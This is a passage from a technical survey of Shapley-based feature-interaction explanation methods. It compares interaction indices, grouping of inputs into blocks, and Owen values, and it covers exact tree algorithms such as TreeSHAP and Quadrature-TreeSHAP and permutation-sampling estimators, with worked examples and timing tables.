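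Faith-Shap gives the most natural answer in the example of the job for eleven people. At order 2, it gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description of the job. The k-Shapley values are 0.5 for each person and 0 for each pair. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone produces nothing. It then has to give each pair 0.1 to reach the full team's output of 5.5, so friction between colleagues appears as cooperation. If the friction is 0.2 per pair, the full team produces nothing, and Shapley–Taylor gives every person and every pair 0, even though every team of two to ten people produces something.

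The k-Shapley values are easy to extend to higher orders. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the SII does not depend on k, so the order-3 explanation is the order-2 explanation plus a correction. Faith-Shap, by contrast, solves a separate fitting problem for each k.

Bordt and von Luxburg also prove that the three indices give identical scores, equal to the Möbius coefficients, when the model has no interactions above order k. Any disagreement between the indices therefore comes from interactions above order k, which they don't report. If a model's Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores differ noticeably at order 2, pairwise interactions are probably not enough to describe the model.

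### Fewer scores but the same number of model calls

Like the SII, all three indices average a pair's discrete derivative over every context and give each context a non-zero weight, so even an exact explanation of order 2 takes 2^n model calls. The exceptions are the Shapley–Taylor scores below order k, which need only the subsets of their own group. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluated all the subsets in their experiments, which used datasets with few columns.

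Limiting the order reduces the number of calls only if the model itself has low order. Tsai and colleagues show that exact Faith-Shap scores can then be computed in polynomial time. The number of calls depends on the model's order, which can be higher than the explanation's. If a model on 100 features has three-way terms and the analyst wants only pairs, the calculation must still include the triples, which brings the total to 166,751 calls.

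The order of a model is hard to guess from the task or from its accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg compared four types of classifier on four tabular datasets and calculated the average size of the groups in each model's Möbius decomposition, weighted by effect size. This average is 1 by construction for the additive model, which has no interactions, but it varied widely among the other three types. The k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by looking at the most similar known cases, had very high-order interactions and still tended to be less accurate than the additive model. On the more complex datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive model, so a moderate amount of interaction seemed useful.

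High-order scores are also sensitive to errors in the value function. When an analyst fills in missing table columns with values from a dataset, each output is a sample average with some random error. The Möbius coefficient of seven features combines 128 such outputs with alternating signs. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on artificial checkerboard functions with a single interaction, using between 100 and a million data points per output. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring its size would have taken a prohibitive number of data points. With too few data points, the estimates showed lower-order interactions that did not exist.

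### Merging features into blocks

Grouping the inputs reduces n and therefore the number of model calls. The analyst divides the input into blocks, such as phrases or sentences in a text or patches in an image, and keeps or removes each block as a whole. A 224 by 224 image, for example, has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The table shows the effect for a text of 300 words, made up of 15 sentences with 20 words each.

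| Unit | n | Masks | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 300 | 2.04 × 10^90 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 |
| Five-word phrase | 60 | 1.15 × 10^18 | 1,770 | 34,220 |
| Sentence | 15 | 32,768 | 105 | 455 |

At a tenth of a second per call, computing interactions of every order exactly takes 55 minutes for the sentences and would take 3.7 billion years for the phrases. A moderate reduction in n, such as grouping the inputs into phrases, therefore doesn't make exact computation feasible. It does help methods that only sample masks, because they have 1,770 pairs to estimate instead of 44,850.

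Grouping words into sentences loses detail. The explanation no longer shows interactions between words in the same sentence, which make up only 2,850 of the 44,850 pairs but include most negations and idioms. The other 42,000 pairs connect different sentences, and each of the 105 sentence-pair scores combines 400 of them.

When features are merged into blocks, an AND term whose members lie in several blocks becomes a term for those blocks, while one whose members all lie in the same block becomes part of that block's own effect. In the three-feature game, merging features 1 and 2 makes their AND term of 1 part of the merged block's own effect, and the three-way term of 0.6 becomes an interaction between that block and feature 3. Merging therefore lowers the order of the game as well as the number of features. In "Her acting never fails to impress", an analyst who treats "never fails" as one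 feature gets a correct positive score for it and needs no interactions, but can no longer see that each word is negative on its own.

Different blocks can give quite different explanations of the same model:

| Blocks | Effect of the first block alone | Effect of the second block alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| {1,3} and {2} | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 |

With the second choice, the strong link between features 1 and 2 appears as a link between feature 2 and a block containing features 1 and 3. An analyst could not tell that feature 3 contributes little to that link.

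Merging can also change the scores of features outside the block. When features 1 and 2 form a block, the Shapley value of feature 3 rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The three-way term now has two members instead of three, so feature 3 receives half of the 0.6 instead of a third. Splitting a sentence in two can therefore change the score of another sentence.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, measured how the number of regions an image is divided into affects accuracy when the number of model calls is fixed. They used a photograph of an astronaut and replaced the model with a function that sums the brightness inside the face and adds random noise, so they knew the correct answer. They divided the picture into more and more regions and estimated each region's score from 300 random masks. The estimates correlated strongly with the correct answer when there were far fewer than 150 regions.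 The correlation fell rapidly as the number approached 150 and then 300, and eventually dropped towards zero. In a similar demonstration with 800 masks, about 60 regions were enough to locate the face, while treating some 10,000 pixels as separate features produced only noise.

Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the drop to a limit on how much information a fixed number of noisy outputs can carry, which would apply to any method. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a regression with 300 unknowns and 300 observations works poorly in any case. They also tested only one image and an artificial function, and estimated only single-region scores. Estimating interactions would make the problem worse, because a regression that includes all pairs has more than 300 unknowns, and so more unknowns than observations, once there are 24 regions.

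### From coarse units to fine ones

An analyst can recover some of the lost detail by starting with large units and splitting only the important ones. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) does this for language models that answer questions from long collections of documents. It first computes a Shapley value for each document, then splits the high-scoring documents into sentences and the high-scoring sentences into words. Enouen and colleagues report that word-level explanations took minutes instead of hours, and document-level explanations took seconds. Part of this gain came from making each model call faster, for example by guessing that the model's answer to a masked prompt would match an earlier answer and checking the guess in one step, so the speed-up does not show how much time selective splitting saved by itself.

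*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method called MExGen. It uses grammatical analysis to divide the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, so that the units make sense to a reader. It scores the sentences, splits a few of them, and then scores the mixture of sentences and smaller units. For the 300-word text, splitting one sentence into four phrases and keeping the other 14 sentences whole gives 18 units. Exact computation would take 262,144 calls, or about seven hours. MExGen instead uses approximations that require a number of calls proportional to the number of units.

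Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default method for text, which forms its own clusters of tokens. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the model's output changed. A larger area under the resulting curve means the method found more of the parts that matter to the output.

| Task and model | MExGen (best version) | MExGen, removing one unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
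|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| News summaries (XSUM), Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Question answering (SQuAD), Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The middle column shows a baseline that removes each unit once and records the change. For DistilBart, even this crude method did much better than PartitionSHAP, which suggests that the choice of units accounted for much of the improvement. For Flan-UL2, a much larger model, the baseline did worse than PartitionSHAP, which is evidence against this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company and found no significant preference between sentence-only explanations and explanations with several levels.

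Researchers still use this approach. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, uses MExGen to score the sentences of a passage, then splits only the top-ranked sentence into words.

All of these methods compute scores for single units and use them to choose what to split. They could miss interactions because a unit that matters can have a score of zero. Bordt and von Luxburg note that this happens when a feature takes part in several effects with opposite signs. Suppose a sentence alone lowers the output by 0.5 and has an AND term of 1 with another sentence. Its Shapley value is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so these methods would never split it. Ranking the sentences by their pair scores as well would catch this case. With 15 sentences, that takes no extra calls if the analyst has already run all 32,768 masks.

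L-SHAP, one of MExGen's approximations, removes units only within a fixed distance of the unit it is scoring. This keeps the number of calls low, but two sentences at opposite ends of a document are never removed together, so the outputs contain no information about their interaction.

### Selecting a few features

A more drastic option is to choose a handful of words or phrases in advance and compute interactions only among them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* to study how a model's interactions change during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on examples of a particular task. They needed explanations for many inputs at many points in training. They report that fewer than ten salient pieces of text are often enough to capture how a model reaches its output. Ten pieces have only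 1,024 masks, and computing all the interactions for one input took 30 to 50 seconds on average.

With preselection, the analyst must decide what to do with the rest of the text, and this choice affects the scores. If the analyst selects features 1 and 2 in the three-feature game, their interaction is 1.6 with feature 3 always present and 1 with it always absent, while the SII is 1.3. Preselection thus holds the unselected features fixed instead of averaging over their presence and absence. For a language model, leaving the other words in place has the advantage of keeping the input mostly normal text.

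Zhang and colleagues show that their interactions closely reproduce the model's outputs on all masks of the selected words. However, their method starts with enough terms to fit any set of outputs on those masks, so a close match is weak evidence that the selection included everything important. This is less of a problem for their study than for explaining a single answer, because they were interested in the average size of interactions over many inputs.

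### Owen values

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a way to use groups and still score their individual members. The Shapley value averages a feature's marginal contributions over every order in which the features can arrive, while the Owen value uses only the orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. When a feature arrives, every other group is therefore either completely present or completely absent, but its own group can be partly present.

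With the groups {1,2} and {3}, the three-feature game has four permitted orders: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 1 contributes 0, 1, 0 and 1.6 in these orders, so its Owen value is 0.65, compared with a Shapley value of 0.7. The Owen values of features 2 and 3 are 0.65 and 0.8. The values of features 1 and 2 add up to 1.3, the Shapley value of the block they form. In general, the Owen values within a block add up to the block's Shapley value, so they divide its score among its members and remain consistent with the block-level explanation.

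Owen values also need fewer model calls than Shapley values. In the 300-word text, scoring the words of one sentence means combining the 2^20 subsets of its words with the 2^14 ways of keeping or removing the other 14 sentences. That makes 2^34 masks, or about 17 billion, compared with 2^300 for Shapley values. If each sentence is also divided into four phrases of five words, scoring the words of one phrase takes 2^5 × 2^3 × 2^14 masks, or about 4.2 million.

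The extreme case is a binary tree, which halves the text repeatedly until it reaches single words. With 256 words, the tree has eight levels. At each level the other half is either present or absent, so each word has only 2^8 = 256 possible contexts. Enouen and colleagues note that earlier work applying Owen values to text used only binary trees, and they designed their method for general hierarchies of documents, sentences and words.

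The Owen value takes less computation because it is a different score from the Shapley value, not an approximation of it, so more computation would not bring the two closer together. It depends on the tree, and a tree that follows the word order treats distant words differently from neighbouring ones. For example, if "not" at the start of a text reverses the meaning of a word near the end, the Owen value of "not" reflects that interaction only through contexts where the entire second half of the text is present.

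## Exact interaction algorithms for decision trees, 2018 to 2026

The structure of decision trees makes exact interaction scores practical to compute, even for tables with hundreds of columns. There is no need to limit the interaction order or merge inputs, which both lose detail to save computation. Tree ensembles, such as those built with XGBoost and LightGBM, are also among the most accurate models for tabular data.

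A decision tree routes an input through a series of splits, each comparing one feature with a threshold, to a leaf that holds the output. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, and each tree's output is a sum with one term per leaf. Interaction scores add up in the same way, so a method for computing one leaf's scores is enough to compute the scores for the whole ensemble.

Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features in the splits along the leaf's path. Keeping or removing any other feature changes nothing, so a group that contains such a feature has a discrete derivative of zero for that leaf. Two features can interact only if they occur together on some path. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, and each path has at most six features, which form 15 pairs, so at most 960 pairs can have a non-zero score. A table with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs.

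### Two ways to remove a feature from a tree

When a tree splits on a removed feature, path-dependent removal follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows at that split that took it. Interventional removal replaces the removed features with values from a row of background data, runs the tree, and averages the outputs over many such rows.

The two methods define different value functions, and the difference can be large. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if two binary features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The training data has ten rows: four with (1,1), four with (0,0), and one each with (1,0) and (0,1). The table shows the results for the input (1,1). Its last row gives the average output over the training rows that match the kept features. This is the conditional option, which makes exact computation NP-hard in general.

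| Removal method | ν(none) | ν({1}) | ν({2}) | ν({1,2}) | Shapley values | SII of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 1 at the top | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 at the top | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 and 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Interventional | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Conditional average | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | −0.2 |

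Swapping the two splits doesn't change the tree's predictions, but it swaps the two features' path-dependent Shapley values. The pair's score stays the same here only because the data is symmetric in the two features. *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) describes path-dependent removal as an approximation to the conditional average that implicitly assumes independent features. The features in this example are correlated, and the approximation gets the sign of their interaction wrong.

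Zern and colleagues prefer interventional scores because these scores depend only on the tree's predictions and the background data. One weakness is that mixing two rows can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a pregnant man, and the tree's output for these combinations affects the scores.

### TreeSHAP's pairwise scores

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), one of the papers behind the TreeSHAP algorithm, introduced the first exact interaction scores for trees. TreeSHAP computes path-dependent Shapley values in polynomial time by keeping totals for each subset size instead of listing the subsets. To get the SII of a pair, it computes the Shapley value of feature i with feature j always present and subtracts the value with j always absent.

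A tree with one non-zero leaf illustrates this algorithm and the later ones. Suppose the leaf has the value 16, its path splits on features 1, 2 and 3, and the input satisfies all three splits. Of the training rows that reach each split, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 respectively continue towards the leaf. With every feature removed, the output is 16 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1. Keeping feature 1 or feature 2 doubles the output, and keeping feature 3 quadruples it, regardless of which other features are kept.

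When feature 3 is present, feature 1 adds 4 without feature 2 and 8 with it, so feature 1's Shapley value is 6. When feature 3 is absent, feature 1 adds 1 or 2, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The SII of {1,3} is therefore 6 − 1.5 = 4.5.

TreeSHAP returns a matrix of scores that splits each pair's SII equally between two entries, one on each side of the diagonal. The diagonal holds the main effects, each of which is a feature's Shapley value minus half the SII of every pair that includes the feature. Feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4 and belongs to pairs with SIIs of 2.5 and 4.5, so its main effect is 4 − (2.5 + 4.5)/2 = 0.5. Bordt and von Luxburg's k-Shapley values use the same correction at order 2. With this correction, the whole matrix adds up to 15, the difference between the prediction of 16 and the baseline of 1. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), these were the first interaction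 scores for individual predictions, apart from listing decision paths.

For one tree and one input, the pairwise calculation takes time proportional to the number of nodes times D² times n, where D is the depth of the tree and n is the number of features. The factor n is there because the calculation is repeated for each feature. Zern and colleagues timed TreeSHAP on 1,000 trees of depth 8 and a dataset with 613 columns. For 100 inputs, the single-feature scores took 0.1 seconds and the pairwise scores took 30 seconds.

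### Interventional scores

Zern and colleagues found a simple formula for interventional scores. With a single background row, each leaf imposes a condition on every feature in its path:

- If both the input and the background row satisfy the feature's splits, it makes no difference whether the feature is present.
- If only the input satisfies them, the feature must be present.
- If only the background row satisfies them, the feature must be absent.
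- If neither satisfies them, no mask reaches the leaf.

A group has a non-zero score for this leaf only if each of its members must be present or must be absent. Let a be the number of features outside the group that must be present, and b the number outside it that must be absent. The group's SII is then the leaf's value times

±1 / ((a + b + 1) × C(a + b, a))

where C(a + b, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from a + b. The sign is negative if an odd number of the group's members must be absent. The fraction is the probability that, in the random order behind the SII weights, all a features come before the group and all b features come after it.

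In the two-feature example, the leaf with value 1 requires both features to be present only when the background row is (0,0). Four of the ten background rows are (0,0), and for these a and b are both 0, so the score is 1. For the other six, at least one feature makes no difference, so the score is 0. The average is 0.4, as in the table.

The algorithm goes through the tree once for each background row. Computing all pairwise scores takes time proportional to the product of the number of background rows, the number of nodes and D². The earlier interventional version of TreeSHAP had a factor of D × n in place of D². The new algorithm also works for trees with a linear regression in each leaf, for which no efficient method previously existed.

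A large background dataset still makes this slow, so Zern and colleagues also grouped background rows that have the same outcomes at the tree's splits. After one pass over the background data, explaining an input takes time proportional to 3^D × D² for a tree of depth D, regardless of the number of rows. The base is 3 because the calculation can follow the input and the background rows together, the input alone, or the background rows alone at each split. At depth 10, 3^D is 59,049, and at depth 20 it is about 3.5 billion, so this version suits shallow trees.

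Zern and colleagues tested grouping on 500 trees of depth 10 and a superconductor dataset with 79 columns. Without grouping, pairwise scores for 100 inputs took 12.3 seconds with 1,000 sampled background rows. With grouping, they took 2.0 seconds with all of the roughly 16,000 training rows, plus 3.4 seconds of preparation. Using all the rows also avoids sampling error. On one dataset, single-feature scores from 100 background rows had an average R² of 0.79 against the scores from the full background, and 1,000 rows raised this to 0.98.

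### Any order through polynomial arithmetic

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extended path-dependent scores to feature groups of any size with an algorithm called TreeSHAP-IQ. The algorithm builds on a polynomial that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for single features.

For each feature j on a leaf's path, let q_j be the factor by which keeping the feature multiplies the leaf's output. This is 1 divided by the share of rows that continue towards the leaf, or 0 if the input fails the split. If a feature appears in several splits, their factors multiply. With R as the leaf's output when every feature is absent, the polynomial for a path with three features is

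G(y) = R × (q₁ + y)(q₂ + y)(q₃ + y)

Expanding the product collects all subsets of the same size in one coefficient. The SII weights depend only on subset size, so a few coefficients are enough to compute the SII without listing the subsets.

To score the pair {1,2}, the algorithm divides G by the factors for features 1 and 2 and multiplies the result by (q₁ − 1)(q₂ − 1). In the one-leaf example, R is 1 and the q's are 2, 2 and 4. The division leaves 4 + y, and the multiplier is 1. The coefficients 4 and 1 are the pair's discrete derivatives with and without feature 3, and their average, 2.5, is the SII.

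TreeSHAP-IQ goes through each tree once per input. At each split, it updates all C(n − 1, s − 1) groups of size s that contain the split's feature. Its running time is proportional to the number of leaves times D × C(n − 1, s − 1), and its memory use to D² × C(n, s). Changing the weights gives other indices, including the Banzhaf index and Shapley–Taylor. For Faith-Shap, it gives only the highest-order scores. TreeSHAP-IQ can also compute interventional scores, but this requires a separate run for each background row.

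The speed-up over trying every mask depends on the number of features. Muschalik and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 10,000 times on a credit dataset with 20 features, about 10 times on a dataset with 12, and none on the California housing data, which has eight features and so only 256 masks.

### Quadrature-TreeSHAP

The factor C(n − 1, s − 1) counts many groups of features that never occur together on a path. With 54 features, the factor is 53 for pairs but about 2.9 million for groups of six. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (May 2026), Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu leave out such groups by considering only the features on the current path. They also replace the polynomial's coefficients with its values at a few points. Their method uses path-dependent removal, which they describe as the most widely used option because it is fast.

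The derivation starts by keeping each feature outside the group S at random with probability p. Feature j multiplies the leaf's output by 1 when absent and by q_j when present, so its average factor is (1 − p) + p·q_j. With α_j = q_j − 1, this is 1 + α_j·p. The features are kept independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. For members of the group, the subtraction in the discrete derivative leaves q_j − 1 = α_j. The expected discrete derivative is therefore

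B_S(p) = R × (product of α_j over S) × (product of 1 + α_j·p over the other features on the path)

At p = 1/2, this is the Banzhaf index. Averaging over all values of p gives the SII:

SII(S) = ∫₀¹ B_S(p) dp

This works because a particular context of t features occurs with probability p^t × (1 − p)^(n − s − t). Integrating this probability over p from 0 to 1 gives t!(n − s − t)!/(n − s + 1)!, which is the SII weight of that context.

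In the one-leaf example, the α's are 1, 1 and 3. For the pair {1,2}, the polynomial is 1 + 3p, which equals 1 when feature 3 is absent (p = 0) and 4 when it is present (p = 1). Its integral from 0 to 1 is 2.5. For feature 1 alone, the polynomial is (1 + p)(1 + 3p) = 1 + 4p + 3p², and its integral over the same interval, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, is the Shapley value.

If the input fails a split, α is −1 and the factor is 1 − p. Suppose the leaf on the other side of the split on feature 3 also had the value 16. Three quarters of the rows go there, so its R is 3 and its polynomial for {1,2} is 3(1 − p). Adding the two leaves' polynomials gives 1 + 3p + 3 − 3p = 4 for every p. The result doesn't depend on feature 3 because that split no longer affects the output.

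The last step computes the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which avoids expanding the polynomial. This method evaluates the polynomial at a few fixed points and takes a weighted average. With g points, it is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2g − 1. The pair's polynomial, 1 + 3p, has degree 1, so one point, p = 0.5, gives the exact integral, 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Feature 1's polynomial has degree 2, and one point gives 3.75 instead of 4. Two points, at about 0.211 and 0.789, give values of about 1.979 and 6.021, and their average is exactly 4.

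If a path has d distinct features, the polynomial for a group of s features has degree at most d − s, so (d − s + 1)/2 points, rounded up, give the exact integral. Larger groups need fewer points; for example, on a path with ten features, single features need five points and groups of three need four.

### Why eight points suffice

Wettenstein and colleagues use eight points for trees of any depth. This is exact for pairs as long as no path has more than 17 distinct features. Ten of their twelve test ensembles meet this condition, so only the other two test whether eight points are enough when the theory requires more.

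The harder of these was an ensemble for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and had up to 48 distinct features on a path. Wettenstein and colleagues compared their single-feature scores with those of an earlier method, TreeGrad-Shap, which used 26 points for this ensemble. Across the nine ensembles that both methods could handle, including this one, the largest difference was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost returns. Six points gave fairly accurate scores, and using more than eight brought no visible improvement. These tests covered only single features, but pairs should be no harder because their polynomials have a lower degree.

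On the same dataset, the older TreeSHAP became unstable in trees deeper than 32 levels. It adds and subtracts large coefficients that nearly cancel, which magnifies rounding errors. Quadrature avoids this because none of the factors 1 + α_j·p is negative.

With a fixed number of points, the time for groups of size s is proportional to the number of nodes times d^(s − 1). Using enough points for an exact result would add another factor of d. For pairs, the method replaces TreeSHAP's factor of D² × n with d. A fixed set of eight points also suits modern processors, which can apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

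### Timings and release

Wettenstein and colleagues compared the XGBoost implementations of both algorithms on three ensembles for each of four datasets. The table shows some of the times for computing all pairwise scores of 100 inputs on a CPU.

| Ensemble | Features | Trees | Most features on a path | TreeSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, large | 8 | 1,000 | 8 | 59.6 s | 15.7 s | 3.8 |
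| Adult income, large | 14 | 1,000 | 14 | 32.5 s | 2.4 s | 13.5 |
| Forest cover, large | 54 | 8,000 | 14 | 2.8 s | 0.05 s | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small | 784 | 100 | 6 | 15.5 s | 2.1 s | 7.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 784 | 10,000 | 16 | over 600 s | 12.9 s | unknown |

TreeSHAP finished within ten minutes on ten of the twelve ensembles. On these, the new method was 3.8 to 58 times faster, with a median of 12.9. The largest gain is not typical, because the trees in that ensemble average only 2.4 leaves. The gain for the small Fashion-MNIST ensemble is modest considering its 784 features, probably because much of the time goes into writing the output. The output contains scores for 306,936 feature pairs in each of ten clothing classes, and most of these scores are zero.

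On a graphics processor, the new method was faster on eight of the eleven ensembles with a baseline and slower on the other three, where it took up to 2.3 times as long.

Wettenstein and colleagues compared Python implementations of their method and TreeSHAP-IQ on higher-order interactions. Their method was 19 to 26 times faster for triples. On one forest-cover ensemble, the speed-up grew from 12 times for pairs to 1,209 times for groups of six. The 1,209 figure comes from a single input, but the formulas also predict a large gain. At each split, TreeSHAP-IQ has about 2.9 million groups of six to consider among 54 features, while even the longest path in this ensemble has only 18 features, which form 6,188 groups of six that contain the split's feature.

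According to the release notes *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, XGBoost made the method its standard TreeSHAP implementation in that version. XGBoost (2026) also announced exact pairwise scores for trees that predict several outputs at once. Users call the same function as before, and it returns only single-feature or pairwise scores. Version 3.4.0 extended the range of tree depths that the GPU version supports, according to the notes for *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)*.

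### A closed formula for each leaf

Thies and colleagues generalised the interventional formula to other indices in 2026. They needed the general version for trees that imitate another model, where each split tests whether a feature is present, but it also applies to the conditions that an input and a background row impose on a leaf.

Suppose a leaf with value c requires r features to be present and ℓ features to be absent. If the group S contains any feature without a requirement, its score is zero. Otherwise, let s be the size of the group and u the number of its members that must be absent. The leaf adds c × λ to the group's score, where

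λ = Σ (−1)^(i + u) × C(ℓ − u, i) × q(i + u + r), summed over i from 0 to ℓ − u

Here q(t) is the share of an AND term with t features that counts towards the group's score. For the SII, it is 1/(t − s + 1). The formula comes from writing "absent" as 1 minus "present" and multiplying out, which turns the leaf into a sum of AND terms with alternating signs.

For example, suppose a leaf has value 6 and requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent. Its contribution is the sum of an AND term of 6 for {1,2} and an AND term of −6 for {1,2,3}. The SII of {1,2} is all of the first term plus half of the second, or 6 − 3 = 3. The SII of {1,3} is half of the second term, or −3.

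For the two classic indices, the sum simplifies to the formula that Zern and colleagues had found for the SII and to ±1/2^(ℓ + r − s) for the Banzhaf index. The same approach covers ten indices in total, including Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap at every order.

Computing one score takes a single pass over the leaves, so the time is proportional to the number of nodes, regardless of the size of the group. Extracting a tree's Fourier coefficients, by contrast, can take time exponential in its depth. With background data, the calculation covers every combination of leaf and background row. Thies and colleagues used 50 background rows to compute exact scores for tables with up to 1,776 columns. They needed these scores as a reference for testing approximate methods.

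The formula also limits how many scores can be non-zero. Each path in a tree of depth D has at most C(D, s) groups of size s, so the number of non-zero scores for that size is at most the number of leaves times C(D, s). Across all group sizes, the limit is the number of leaves times 2^D.

### What still grows with the order

The table gives the time to explain one input with one tree, up to a constant factor. For an ensemble, these times add up over the trees.

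| Method | Removal | Group size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | 2 | nodes × D² × n |
| Zern and colleagues, row by row | Interventional | 2 | background rows × nodes × D² |
| Zern and colleagues, grouped rows | Interventional | 2 | 3^D × D², after preparation |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Path-dependent | s | leaves × D × C(n − 1, s − 1) |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | s | nodes × d^(s − 1) |
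| Leaf formula, one background row | Interventional | s | nodes × number of scores requested |

In the newer methods, the number of feature groups depends on the number of features on a path instead of the number of columns, but it can still grow with the order. A path with six features contains 15 pairs, 20 triples and only six groups of five, so shallow trees are manageable at any order. A path with 16 features contains 120 pairs, 560 triples and 12,870 groups of eight.

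Computing interactions for large ensembles is slow even at order 3. Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 38 seconds to compute the triples for one input with the large Adult income ensemble. On the large California housing ensemble, neither it nor TreeSHAP-IQ finished within ten minutes. The eight features form only 56 triples, but the ensemble's roughly 3.7 million leaves made the computation slow. These were Python implementations, and compiled code would be faster. With so few features, running the ensemble on all 256 masks may also be faster than either algorithm.

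Storing the results also becomes a problem if a program reserves space for every group of features. The shapiq package stores interventional scores in a complete array only if the array would hold at most a million entries. For 100 features, this limit allows groups of up to three, but adding groups of four would require about 4.1 million entries. Storing only the groups whose features share a path avoids most of these entries.

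High orders may often be unnecessary. Muschalik and colleagues computed all 137,979 scores up to order 7 for one prediction on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features. The effects were small by order 5 and almost zero at orders 6 and 7.

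## From sampling permutations to reusing every model call: SHAP-IQ, 2009 to 2023

The tree algorithms compute interactions from a model's splits, so they don't work on neural networks, which have none. If a network has more than about 20 features, the analyst usually has to estimate interactions from a sample of masks.

*Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) presented the oldest method of this kind, which estimates Shapley values. The method averages a feature's marginal contributions over randomly drawn orderings of the features rather than over every ordering. For each ordering drawn, it starts with the empty mask and adds the features one at a time, and each change in the output is a sample of the added feature's marginal contribution. In the three-feature game, the ordering 2-3-1 produces the outputs 0, 0, 0.5 and 2.1, so feature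 2 contributes 0, feature 3 contributes 0.5 and feature 1 contributes 1.6.

Each ordering provides a sample for all n features and takes only n − 1 new model calls, because every ordering shares the empty and full masks. The contributions in each ordering add up to 2.1, so the estimates sum to the prediction even after one ordering. With interactions, however, one ordering does not provide a sample for every score.

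### Groups that stand together

In 2022, Tsai and colleagues extended the method to interactions, as did Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues in *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure*. The SII weights treat the group S as a single block in a random ordering. So when the members of S happen to be adjacent in an ordinary random ordering, the features ahead of them are a correctly weighted context. If any other feature separates them, the ordering provides no sample for S.

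There are (n − s + 1)! ways to arrange the block and the other features, and s! ways to arrange the members within the block. The probability that a group of s features stands together is therefore

s!(n − s + 1)!/n!

For a pair, this is 2/n, or 10% with 20 features. For a triple, it is 6/(20 × 19), or about 1.6%.

The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this problem. Its weights correspond to using the features that come before a group's first member in an ordering as the context, so every ordering provides a context for every group of the highest order. But each ordering requires one discrete derivative per group, and the derivative of a group of k features needs 2^k outputs. The table gives the counts for 20 features.

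| Group size | Number of groups | Groups together in one ordering | Share of groups | Outputs per ordering, SII | Outputs per ordering, Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 19 | 10% | 76 | 760 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 18 | 1.6% | 144 | 9,120 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 17 | 0.35% | 272 | 77,520 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 16 | 0.10% | 512 | 496,128 |

Each sample requires 2^k model outputs with either index. Some of these outputs are the same, so storing them reduces the number of model calls. For neighbouring pairs, three of the four outputs also occur when the features enter one at a time, so the 76 outputs require only 38 new model calls.

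The SII estimate must divide by the number of sampled orderings in which the group's features are adjacent, not by the total number sampled. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues omit this division from the formula in the main text but include it in their pseudocode. Without it, every pair score among 20 features would be ten times too small.

Gutiérrez and colleagues show that a pair's estimate is unbiased and has a variance of σ²/m after m samples, where σ² is the variance of the pair's discrete derivative across contexts. They also bound σ² using the derivative's range. If the output lies between 0 and 1 and adding a feature never lowers it, the derivative lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. Keeping the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes up to 1.96²/0.05², or about 1,537, samples per pair. With 20 features, that means roughly 15,400 orderings and 584,000 model calls,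 more than half the number needed for exact computation. The worst case is rare, though, and about 6,000 calls are enough if the derivative has a standard deviation of 0.1.

### One sum for every group

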